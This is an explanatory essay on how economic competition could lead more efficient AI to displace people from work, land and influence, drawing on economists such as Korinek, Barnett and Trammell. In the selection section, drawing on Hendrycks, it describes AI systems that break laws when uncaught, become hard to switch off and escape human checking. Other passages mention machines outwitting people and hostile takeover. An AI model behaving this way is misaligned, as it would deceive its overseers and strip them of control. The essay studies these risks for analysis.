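# How economic competition could lead more efficient AI to displace people

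## What the claim is and the economics behind it

The argument is that more efficient AI could displace people from the economy without any machine attacking them. If AI does productive work at lower cost than people do, competition between firms and between states moves work, income and scarce resources towards it. The usual illustration is the working horse. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88 percent, from about 26.5 million in 1915 to about 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*).

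Engines replaced horses because they could do the same work for less than it cost to keep a horse, not because anyone was hostile to horses. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study from the American South which found that replacing mules with tractors for certain operations cut operating expenses per acre by up to half. Farmers did not have to decide whether to give up horses altogether. Ploughing took more power than any other job, so many farms kept one or two horses that they didn't need for the rest of the year. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, a tractor was already worth having if it cost less than those extra horses.

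Horses lost their land as well as their work. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* that a mature farm horse ate about three acres' worth of crops a year. Feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and gave most of the horses' former pasture to cattle.

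Earlier inventions had done little to reduce demand for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts that after the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also raised demand for horses to take passengers and goods to the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The combustion engine eventually replaced horses at almost every task. This took decades because the first petrol tractors were huge and could not cultivate a field of growing crops. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. Olmstead and Rhode date the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate growing crops to 1924.

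Tractors displaced horses even though feed became cheaper as tractors spread (the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930). The likely reason, raised in the discussion beneath the horse essay, is that a horse also needed shelter, a vet and the farmer's time, and the tractor made none of these cheaper. AI could lower the price of far more of the things people need than the tractor did for horses, so people's wages might hold their buying power for longer.

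The comparison between workers and horses fails more seriously in other ways. The economist Wassily Leontief had used it to predict that human labour would be displaced as horses were. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* with a list of differences between the two. People own property, including shares in the firms that would employ the machines. They can vote to tax or restrict those firms, and they can revolt if voting fails. They also buy some things that they want from another person, such as a live play or a good teacher's encouragement. Only this last difference directly protects jobs. The others give people ways to cope with a loss of work, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought was a real possibility.

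Horse numbers eventually recovered. A survey for the American horse industry counted 9.2 million in 2003, most of them kept for sport and companionship. The recovery depended on owners who liked horses and could afford to keep them.

### The claim, step by step

To illustrate the claim, suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm $4,000 a month and an AI system keeps the same books equally well for $400 (both figures are invented).

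1. AI does the task more cheaply.
2. Employers switch to it, or their customers switch to a supplier that has.
3. A rival that keeps its bookkeeper has $3,600 a month less to spend on lower prices or new equipment. It loses ground until it switches too, or closes.
4. Income and resources follow. The bookkeeper's pay now goes partly to customers, through lower prices, and partly to whoever owns the AI system and the chips, land and energy on which it runs. Those owners can outbid the bookkeeper for whatever is scarce.

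No one in this sequence wants to harm the bookkeeper, and the firm's manager may regret what happens. The same reasoning applies to states if a government that relies on people for its administration or army falls behind one that relies on AI.

Each step can fail. The AI system may make errors that cost more than it saves. Customers may prefer a person and pay for one. A firm with weak competitors can keep its staff for years, and a government can tax the gains and redistribute them. Most disagreement about the claim is over how often these things would happen and how long they would last under steady pressure to cut costs.

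### Three outcomes that the debate often confuses

Displacement from work means people no longer earn a living wage because AI does the same work for less. Displacement from resources means people can no longer afford land, energy, food or housing because buyers who use AI pay more for them. Loss of influence means people no longer steer what the economy and the state do, whatever their income.

A shareholder whose profession disappears has been displaced from work but may be richer than before. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published an essay that puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The essay expressly concerns wages, not welfare. People whose wages fell that low could still live well on dividends, state support or charity.

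Conversely, workers can keep their jobs but lose some of their access to land. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes workers whose pay still buys as many manufactured goods as before, but who have to compete for housing with people whom AI has made rich. These workers move to the edge of the city and commute.

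Loss of influence is harder to measure than the other two outcomes, and it matters because the remedies for those two depend on people having influence. Votes and revolts protect people only while governments still have to respond to them. People who lived comfortably on state payments, but had no say over how large the payments were, would have lost their influence without losing their income. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step without anyone seizing power, is mainly about this third outcome.

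### The economics in brief

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If a fourth baker adds $150 a day to what a bakery earns after paying for flour, the owner will pay that baker at most $150 a day. In a competitive market, rival bakeries bid the wage up to about that level. Pay therefore depends on what one more worker adds, which can be small even when the work as a whole is indispensable.

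A standard formula shows how AI enters. Epoch AI's essay writes the output of an economy as

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most one. The wage is the marginal product of labour, a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ. Because a is less than one, the wage falls as L grows, if nothing else changes. And if AI can do any job a person can do, each working copy of it adds to L.

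If a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, for example, an eightfold increase in labour with the same capital halves the wage. If capital also grows eightfold, the wage returns to its original level. The effect of a large increase in AI workers therefore depends on how fast factories, roads and technology grow alongside them. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, machine labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. When one more machine worker arrives, the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses in the short run. In principle, a government could tax away that gain and compensate the workers in full.

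Capital can catch up because it is a *reproducible factor*, meaning that firms can build more of it, such as more robots, with enough investment. A *fixed factor*, such as land, is an input that investment cannot multiply. Suppose the formula includes land, with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, with no change in technology, the wage halves and the rent on land rises about five-hundredfold. Technology would only have to double output from the same inputs to restore the wage, which is a small improvement for a period of thousandfold growth. Epoch AI's essay therefore allows that wages may rise for many years after AI can do all work, but predicts that they will fall later, when invention nears its physical limits and can no longer make up for the scarcity of land and energy.

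*Compute* is the computing capacity that AI runs on, including the chips and the energy to power them. A company that doubles its compute can run about twice as many copies of the same AI system. The world's supply of compute has been doubling every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. This makes AI labour unusually easy to multiply, though each chip still needs electricity and space.

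The *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. If food and shelter cost $15 a day and the best available job pays $10, a person cannot live on their wages. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence in the long run, because people would die, labour would become scarce and pay would rise again. With AI workers, the long-run minimum would instead be the cost of running the AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

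The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to people for their work. Suppose total wages stay at 60 while national income rises from 100 to 600. The labour share drops from 60 percent to 10 percent, though no worker has become poorer in absolute terms. In the simplest long-run case that Korinek and Stiglitz consider, where capital keeps pace with machine labour, the share falls towards zero while the wage stays the same. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of hardship, but better evidence that control over spending is moving from workers to owners of capital.

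*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up when something is used for one purpose. An acre that grows oats for a horse could grow wheat instead, so the horse becomes more expensive to keep as wheat becomes more valuable, even if it eats no more than before. Optimists apply this idea to the time of AI systems, which could be put to more valuable use than some of the work people could do for them, while pessimists apply it to the land and energy that keep people alive.

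### AGI, and what AI can do at the end of 2026

The full argument assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of paid work a person can do, including physical work. A machine that takes over only some tasks can raise demand for workers at others, as the railway did for horses. The definition is broad enough to rule this out, because AGI would do those other tasks too.

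AI at the end of 2026 falls short of that. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But people still direct and check much of this work, and robots cannot yet do most of the manual work of a plumber or nurse. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, predicts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. Neither view rules out a slower displacement, like that of horses on American farms, which worked alongside tractors for decades.

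A *hostile takeover*, in which AI systems with aims of their own seize control against people's will, is a separate danger. Korinek and Stiglitz mention it in a footnote and assume for their analysis that the social and economic system survives. Displacement could still happen under that assumption, with the law in force and every contract honoured, even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

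### The four positions

Two arguments support the claim and two replies oppose it.

The first argument is that AI will price people out of scarce resources. AI and people would be in a Malthusian race, in which both populations grow while depending on the same limited land and energy. Whichever turns resources into output and copies of itself more efficiently would crowd out the other.

The second argument is that competition removes the people who keep humanity in charge, because firms and states that leave decisions to AI do better than those that wait for human judgement.

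However, many economists believe that people will still have well-paid work. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) argues for this view on the grounds that opportunity costs determine who should do what, and people would keep a comparative advantage in something even if AI were better at everything.

Others accept that wages may collapse but argue that people can live off what they own. They expect either that AI will make the shares and land people already hold more valuable, or that governments will spread ownership of such assets more widely.

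## The argument that people will be priced out of scarce resources

For most of history, land was scarce and workers were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution let firms build machines quickly, so workers became the scarce input and wages rose. The post *The Economics of Transformative AI* summarises a talk in which the economist Anton Korinek argues that AI may make workers easy to replace again. If firms can produce labour the way they produce machines, the scarce input becomes whatever they still cannot produce, such as land.

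Korinek and Stiglitz describe a return of scarcity. Once an input in fixed supply limits growth, real wages fall and the owners of that input collect all the gains.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider what would happen if people did not or could not enforce ownership of AI systems, so that the systems acted on their own behalf. People and AI would then be in a Malthusian race, with people using food and housing to raise children and AI systems using energy, silicon and aluminium to add computing power.

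AI is improving quickly both at producing goods and at multiplying. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, while human biology hardly changes. Over the past two centuries, people in rich countries escaped the poverty that Malthus described because production grew faster than population, partly because people chose to have fewer children. Korinek and Stiglitz see no guarantee that this escape will last, and they expect AI to outcompete people in the long run unless governments intervene.

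### From gains from trade to unaffordable land

Early in the race, most people would do well, and most observers would see an ordinary economic boom. AI systems would put only modest pressure on prices, and many of the scarce materials they need, such as silicon, matter little to people. Humanity as a whole would gain from trading with such productive systems. Programmers and owners of intellectual property would do especially well, though people without useful skills would already be losing income.

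As AI systems multiplied, they would compete with people for resources such as land and energy. These would become too expensive for people who had only their limited incomes to spend, who would have to consume less. Eventually the human population would shrink.

Korinek and Stiglitz think people could be displaced without anyone starving. It would be enough for more and more people to decide that they could not afford to give children the space, education and prospects they wanted for them. Some people might economise in stranger ways, such as moving their minds into energy-efficient simulations or taking drugs that reduce how much they need to eat.

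The competitors could also be human. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which wealthy people buy technology that makes them far more intelligent and productive than others. Everyone else would face the same rising prices as if they were bidding against machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that some goods might disappear from the market. If people account for a shrinking share of spending, firms may stop making them goods that require a lot of land or energy, because using that land or energy for AI is more profitable. A dairy farmer, for instance, might lease the pasture to a data centre. People who could still afford slightly more expensive milk might then find that nobody nearby produced it.

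### A model with two populations

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) formally models the competition between people and machines. It treats both as *entities* that supply work, absorb resources and change in number according to how much they absorb, whereas economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects people invest in. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek explains in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, and he argues that the two have the same economic function. This holds even if the machines are not conscious.

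In the simplest version, with land written as W, output is

Y = Wᶜ (Aₕ Lₕ + Aₘ Lₘ)¹⁻ᶜ

Here Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and c is the share of output that goes to landowners in a competitive market. Each person needs an amount sₕ of output to keep the human population constant, and each machine needs sₘ. Both populations are stable when output exactly covers this upkeep:

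sₕ Lₕ + sₘ Lₘ = Y

Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this condition. Korinek first called the set of these combinations the Malthusian frontier, then renamed it the *absorption frontier* later the same year in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018). Each point on the frontier is a lasting division of the economy's resources between people and machines.

If machines are unproductive, each one absorbs more than it adds to output, and more machines always mean fewer people. The picture changes once

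(1 − c) Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

Once machines are somewhat more productive than people, relative to their upkeep, the first ones produce more than they consume, and the surplus can support additional people. They need to be more productive because people in an economy without machines live on both wages and rent from land, while a new machine brings no land with it and has to cover its upkeep through its work alone.

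As an example with invented figures, suppose landowners receive a fifth of output and a machine does twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep. Land that supports one million people without machines could then support 2.6 million people alongside 3.9 million machines. Each machine added beyond that point reduces the number of people the land can support, until at the far end of the frontier it supports 16 million machines and no people.

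At the point where the human population is largest, machines receive only their upkeep, and people receive their wages and all the rent on land. Korinek says this can be seen either as people owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke".

But even at this point, people in the example could not live on their wages. A machine earns just enough to maintain itself, and a person does half as much work as a machine, so a person's wage covers half of their upkeep. The other half comes from rent on land, so even under the arrangement that is best for people in this model, a person without land could not cover their upkeep.

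The economy might not stay at that point. Machines could gain a larger share of resources if they started out owning some, or if they were more productive or more patient than people and so accumulated wealth faster. They could also take resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force.

Korinek argues that firms' need for customers would not stop this from going too far, because in his model an economy can function well with machines producing only for machines. For example, a copper mine could supply a chip factory, which supplied a data centre, which ran the mine. Producers need buyers with something to offer in exchange, but those buyers do not have to be human. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) plan tax policy for such a possibility. In the later of the two stages they analyse, autonomous AGI produces most economic value and uses a growing share of resources for purposes other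 than human consumption.

If machine productivity keeps growing, both human wages and the number of people in Korinek's model fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People own all the land and other fixed inputs, so machines never receive more than their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that people's consumption requires.
- Human labour remains essential for producing something that machines cannot do without.

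By definition, AGI would leave no human labour essential. Machines could avoid competing with people for some resources, such as fertile soil, but both need energy and some kind of site. That leaves ownership as the most promising protection, but people can live from what they own only if their ownership lasts.

### Why wages could fall below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett's argument, in the essay for Epoch AI, doesn't require machines to own anything. Barnett extends the standard formula to include land:

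Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. Barnett justifies this by imagining a second Earth with an exact copy of every worker, tool and field. The two planets together would produce twice as much as one.

Investment cannot create more land, so wages fall when labour and capital grow but the supply of land does not. For the same reason, wages before the Industrial Revolution tended to sink towards subsistence as populations grew.

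Better technology, which raises A, has more than made up for the shortage of land since then. To show that it cannot do so forever, Barnett calculates that productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Without help from technology, wages could fall all the way to the running cost of AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a day's work pays $40 and an AI system can do the same work for $5, including the cost of its hardware. Whoever runs the system can earn $35 a day by adding another copy, so firms will keep adding copies until a day's work pays about $5. If people need $15 a day to live, they cannot push the wage back up by refusing to work, because another copy of the AI can replace each of them. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek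 simulates a rapid transition to AGI and obtains a similar result, with labour and compute earning equal returns after wages collapse.

Barnett expects AI to be cheap to run compared with people, who get tired and have limited memory and concentration because they did not evolve for modern jobs. An AI system without these weaknesses would get more done for each unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain. In an extreme case, so much land would go to computer hardware that a day's wage would no longer buy a day's food. Barnett adds that comparative advantage would not prevent this, because the useful work it can guarantee people might not pay enough to eat.

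Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These figures do not follow from the formula, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to hire people. The 20-year figure doesn't depend on land running short, because AI workers could multiply faster than the factories and roads they need, making physical capital the bottleneck for a time. The 100-year figure relies more on land, energy and the limits of technology.

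The idea that copying could drive wages down to the cost of hardware is older than modern AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers would learn to reproduce a human brain in software before they learned to design an equally capable AI. He called these copies uploads, and later emulations, or *ems*.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to lend a new copy of her the money for its hardware. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. Even if most uploads refused such offers, copies of the few who accepted would multiply until the wage for contract law approached the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of the same person. Uploads who were willing to work hard for very little would become more common because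 they made more copies. In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson put the resulting wage at the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a small share of the cost of training and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job.

This argument depends on the number of workers growing faster than total wealth, but it does not require land to run out. Hanson also did not expect ordinary people to become poor. He expected total wealth to rise, so that people who owned a varied mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, uploads, or "ems", work most of the time for near-subsistence wages while people live comfortably on the margins of em society.

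### What a wage would buy in land

A calculation with Barnett's formula, using illustrative figures, shows that wages could change by very different amounts when measured in goods and in land. Suppose that a = 0.6 and b = c = 0.2. At the start, there is one acre of land per worker, a worker earns $60 a day, and an acre rents for $20 a day, where a dollar always buys the same amount of produced goods. Labour and capital then both grow a thousandfold, while land and technology stay the same. AI makes up almost all of the new labour.

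| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 251 | 251 times as much |
| Daily wage | $60 | $15 | falls to about 25 percent |
| Daily rent per acre | $20 | $5,020 | 251 times as much |
| Land that a day's wage rents for a day | 3 acres | 0.003 acres | falls to a thousandth |

Output grows by a factor of 1,000⁰·⁸, or about 251. Workers still receive 60 percent of output, but there are a thousand times as many of them, human and AI, so each worker's pay falls to about a quarter of what it was. Landowners still receive 20 percent, and the amount of land hasn't changed, so rent per acre rises 251-fold. A day's wage, which used to rent three acres for a day, now rents about 130 square feet, the size of a small bedroom.

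Better technology can restore the amount of goods a worker's wage buys. If inventions multiplied output about fourfold, the worker would earn $60 a day again. But the rent on an acre would also rise fourfold, to about $20,000 a day, and the worker could still afford only 130 square feet.

This is because technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion:

wage = a Y/L

rent per acre = c Y/W

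wage ÷ rent = (a/c) × (W/L)

The wage and the rent both contain Y, and therefore A, but Y and A cancel out of the ratio between them. How much land a wage buys depends only on the amount of land per worker, human or AI. In this formula, no improvement in technology can make up for a thousandfold increase in AI workers competing for the same land.

But people need the food that land produces rather than the land itself. In the example, each acre ends up producing 251 times as much even without new inventions, because a thousand times as much labour and capital goes into farming it. If inventions then quadruple output, and farming improves as much as everything else, a day's wage buys as much food as it did at the start. Feeding one person then takes so little land that its high rent hardly matters.

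Economic incentives should lead inventors to concentrate on this problem. Korinek and Stiglitz consider an economy in which land is the main constraint and other inputs cannot easily replace it. Land then takes a growing share of income, so inventing ways to use less of it becomes more profitable. In the long run, all technical progress in their model is land-saving, and its pace determines the economy's growth rate. Land-saving progress could also make land cheaper relative to wages, which the simpler formula rules out.

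Higher yields would be less help to someone who wanted a house with a garden. Taller buildings can fit more homes on an acre, but they cannot put more gardens next to a particular park or beach. Food may therefore stay cheap while the places where people want to live become unaffordable. Growing food indoors would also help little if energy were the scarce resource.

### How much depends on the assumptions

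Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, worked out when full automation would lower wages. Two questions matter most. One is whether AI replaces workers perfectly, or whether people and machines still make each other a little more productive. The other is what happens to output when labour and capital both double. Holding technology otherwise fixed, Trammell's simplest models give the following effects on wages:

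| When labour and capital double, output... | People and AI still complement each other a little | AI replaces people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| doubles | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Rise | Rise |

Wages fall reliably only when AI is a near-perfect substitute for people and the economy also faces a shortage of something like land. Barnett replied under the post that these were almost exactly the conditions in the Epoch AI essay, and that they were fairly plausible.

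*Perfect substitution* is a demanding assumption because it requires AI to be able to do every job. If AI did almost every job but people remained useful for the rest, growing wealth could raise the value of what only people could do. But rising wages while AI took over jobs would not be good evidence that people would remain useful. Hanson found in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* that wages can at first rise with the productivity of computers, while computers do only the jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and then fall once computers do most jobs.

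The assumption of a *binding fixed factor* is harder to judge. Trammell points out that only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources, which suggests that the shortage of land would lower wages only slightly. In the thousandfold example, if land's share is 5 percent instead of 20, the wage in goods falls by about 29 percent instead of 75. At a 5 percent share, labour and capital would have to increase a trillionfold to bring the wage down to a quarter of its original level.

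A small share today is less reassuring if it grows as land becomes scarcer. A small share also doesn't protect people's access to land, because a thousandfold increase in workers cuts the land a wage can buy to a thousandth, whatever the value of c. Trammell's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that people will be displaced from work than against the claim that they will be priced out of resources.

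Trammell also questions the idea that nobody will pay a person a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, and doubling labour and capital still doubles output, the owners of power plants will be able to charge a lot for it. AI would then be expensive to run too, and wages need not fall. Past evidence gives this view some support. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* estimates that further automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, although workers would receive a smaller share of output. But that estimate also assumes that no fixed input limits the economy, so it doesn't show what would happen if one did.

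Wages could fall even without a shortage of land. Trammell describes an economy in which some capital produces goods by itself and the rest is tools for human workers. If fully automated production improves much faster than the tools, investors will move their money into it, leaving workers with fewer tools and lower wages. To prevent this, the tools have to keep improving too, though they can improve somewhat more slowly than automated production.

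Cheaper AI-made goods can raise or lower the price of land, depending on how much more of them people buy. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models households that buy both automated goods and something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the price of automated goods halves. If households buy the same quantity as before, they have money left over and spend some of it on land, which raises its price. If they buy twice as much, they have nothing left over and the price of land stays the same. If they buy more than twice as much, they have less to spend on land and its price falls.

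This usefully corrects the claim that abundance in one market must cause scarcity in another. However, only households use land in Song's model, so it leaves out competition from AI production, which matters most in the Malthusian race.

*Slowing technical progress* matters most for the timing. If the number of AI workers doubled every two years and capital kept pace, both would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. To keep wages constant in terms of goods, technology would have to improve by about 7 percent a year if the land share were 20 percent, but by only 1.7 percent if it were 5 percent. The lower rate seems easily achievable if AI speeds up research.

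Barnett is surely right that technology cannot improve forever, but a limit that might be thousands of years away is little reason to expect low wages this century. For wages to be low that soon, either AI would have to make most of the possible inventions quickly, bringing the limit much closer, or AI workers would have to multiply faster than technology could compensate for.

It is also unclear how soon energy would become a fixed factor. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, and that more is available beyond the Earth. If AI helped to harvest this energy, it might remain affordable for a long time. But a thousandfold increase in energy use would take up all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, including the sunlight that falls on farms.

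## The argument that competition removes those who keep people in charge

The second argument for displacement concerns selection, the process by which firms, states or AI systems that do better under competition become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose two shipping companies let AI plan their routes. One employs a manager who approves every plan the next morning, and the other sends its ships out at once. If the manager seldom finds a mistake, the second company delivers sooner and charges less. After some years, companies like it have most of the trade, even if everyone in the industry would have preferred a person to approve the plans.

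Nothing in this example requires land to run out or wages to fall. People lose influence, and they could lose it while getting richer.

### Machines that need people

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, gave an early version of the argument in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, he wrote that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. The watch, for example, descended from bulky thirteenth-century clocks and might one day replace clocks altogether. Butler expected machines to overtake their makers, and people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

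Butler thought this might be quite comfortable. Machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, so they would treat people as kindly as people treat their livestock. But machines would need people only until they could reproduce without help, and Butler noticed that people had every reason to give them that ability. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

Butler's reassurance holds only as long as the machines need people. What happened to horses in America is a discouraging precedent, since farmers kept most of them only while they needed their work.

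Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considered what might happen without that need. His competitors are uploads, the software copies of human minds that Hanson had described ten years earlier. An upload could outsource arithmetic, language and even decisions about its personal life to specialised modules. Some uploads might prefer to do these things themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but more efficient rivals would outgrow them. The result might be a rich and highly skilled economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them only repetitive work because humour, friendship and sport add nothing to output.

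Evolution gave people a taste for these things when they helped our ancestors survive, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will keep helping. People today have a lot of slack, in that they can get by without trying to have as many descendants as possible. Hardly any men donate to sperm banks, for example, though it would give them more children. This slack exists because human preferences evolve slowly and children take years to grow up, limitations that don't apply to software that can copy itself in moments.

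Wasteful behaviour survives in nature as a signal, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Play and art might survive for the same reason. Bostrom answers that an auditor could certify an upload's abilities more efficiently, just as lenders trust a bank statement more than an expensive watch.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep its numbers and wealth but become an ever smaller part of a growing world. He questions whether a group in the second position could hold off its competitors in the long run. His remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could change what competition rewards. He wanted to show that a long record of progress is poor evidence that evolution will keep producing things people value, and he did not predict either scenario.

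### Why selfish AI systems might spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to the AI systems that companies are building. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development meets all three because companies adapt AI systems to different purposes, developers build new systems from the code, data and methods of old ones, and customers adopt some systems and abandon others. Web browsers evolved in the same way, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same foundations as its rival, Chrome.

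The mathematics behind this is the *Price equation*. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is any trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The equation holds for genes, browsers and AI systems.

Small differences in growth rate add up over generations. Suppose one design grows by 10 percent per generation and a rival by 5 percent. Even if the faster design starts with a tenth of its rival's numbers, it catches up in about 50 generations. That would take more than a thousand years for people, but about twelve years for AI systems with a new generation every three months. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually last only minutes.

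He expects the traits that spread to be *selfish*, by which he means they help a design multiply at the expense of others. The word implies no intention, so even a program that takes over a task and leaves people without jobs counts as selfish.

One of his examples compares an AI system told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second system will usually behave the same way, but it has an extra option when breaking the law would be advantageous. Similarly, a system that a company has built into all its operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off, regardless of which does better work. Oversight weakens gradually. If an AI system has run good advertising campaigns for a year without needing correction, the company may stop checking its work, then give it a vaguer instruction and a budget.

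Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes would protect people. Animals and people return favours, but only to those who can do something for them, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would resemble one another much more than they resemble people. Groups of cooperators can beat other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. More intelligent systems might also become more moral, but that would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the systems act on them.

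Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the change from Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but nobody can easily follow AlphaZero's reasoning. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that selfish traits spread, because AlphaZero's owners got what they wanted from it.

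### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected a month later in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen asked why anyone would base such a figure on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He named two things a model should include.

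People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and few employers want a ruthless assistant, so AI should evolve to please people, at least at first. People can also use contracts to make AI systems work for them. Economists study how an owner can get good work from an agent whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the owner can take a fixed sum and let the agent keep the rest, which gives the agent every reason to work well. A more cautious agent will want protection against bad luck and, with that protection, will slack a little. If AI systems slacked completely, people would stop investing in them and they would become rarer.

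Hendrycks had anticipated part of this, noting that a system that only appears useful also pleases people, and that training can reward false statements that human judges believe. He also argues that human choice is part of natural selection, rather than a separate force like a breeder's choice of dogs. For example, a manager who picks an AI system to keep the firm competitive is carrying out natural selection. He concludes that selection is certain to operate and that only its intensity is in doubt.

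But the direction of selection is also uncertain. The Price equation does not determine whether the covariance between helping people and being copied is positive or negative. If it is positive, intense selection would make AI more helpful, and verbal arguments cannot show how often it will be positive.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* moves the argument from AI designs to the institutions that use them. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people in part because they need people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems' dependence on people is easier to overlook than this deliberate control, because every society so far has depended on people.

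Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If AI did the work, income would no longer flow mainly to workers. Strikes and boycotts would also lose force, since they rely on people withholding labour or money that somebody needs.

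*Gradual Disempowerment* describes four incentives for firms to make this change:

- Competitors that let AI make decisions may act faster and better than firms that insist on human approval.
- A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the compute, while a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers of people have to obey rules on wages and safety and pay social security contributions, and few such rules apply to AI.
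- Students and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over.

The difference in regulation is the easiest of these to remove, because a legislature could tax AI work as it taxes wages. The loss of investment in skills is more troubling, because it could happen even if the forecasts that prompted it were wrong. If young doctors avoid radiology because they expect AI to take over the work, hospitals will run short of radiologists and will need AI whether or not it is ready. There is direct evidence on the separate question of how hard competition presses firms to replace people.

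Firms could also keep their staff and still lose human judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, considers teams in which AI has distorted people's view of reality or their judgement of what matters. If such teams outcompete people who work without AI, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still approves all of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Official statistics would show a boom. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI outbids them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment if the prices of land and energy rise faster than people's incomes.

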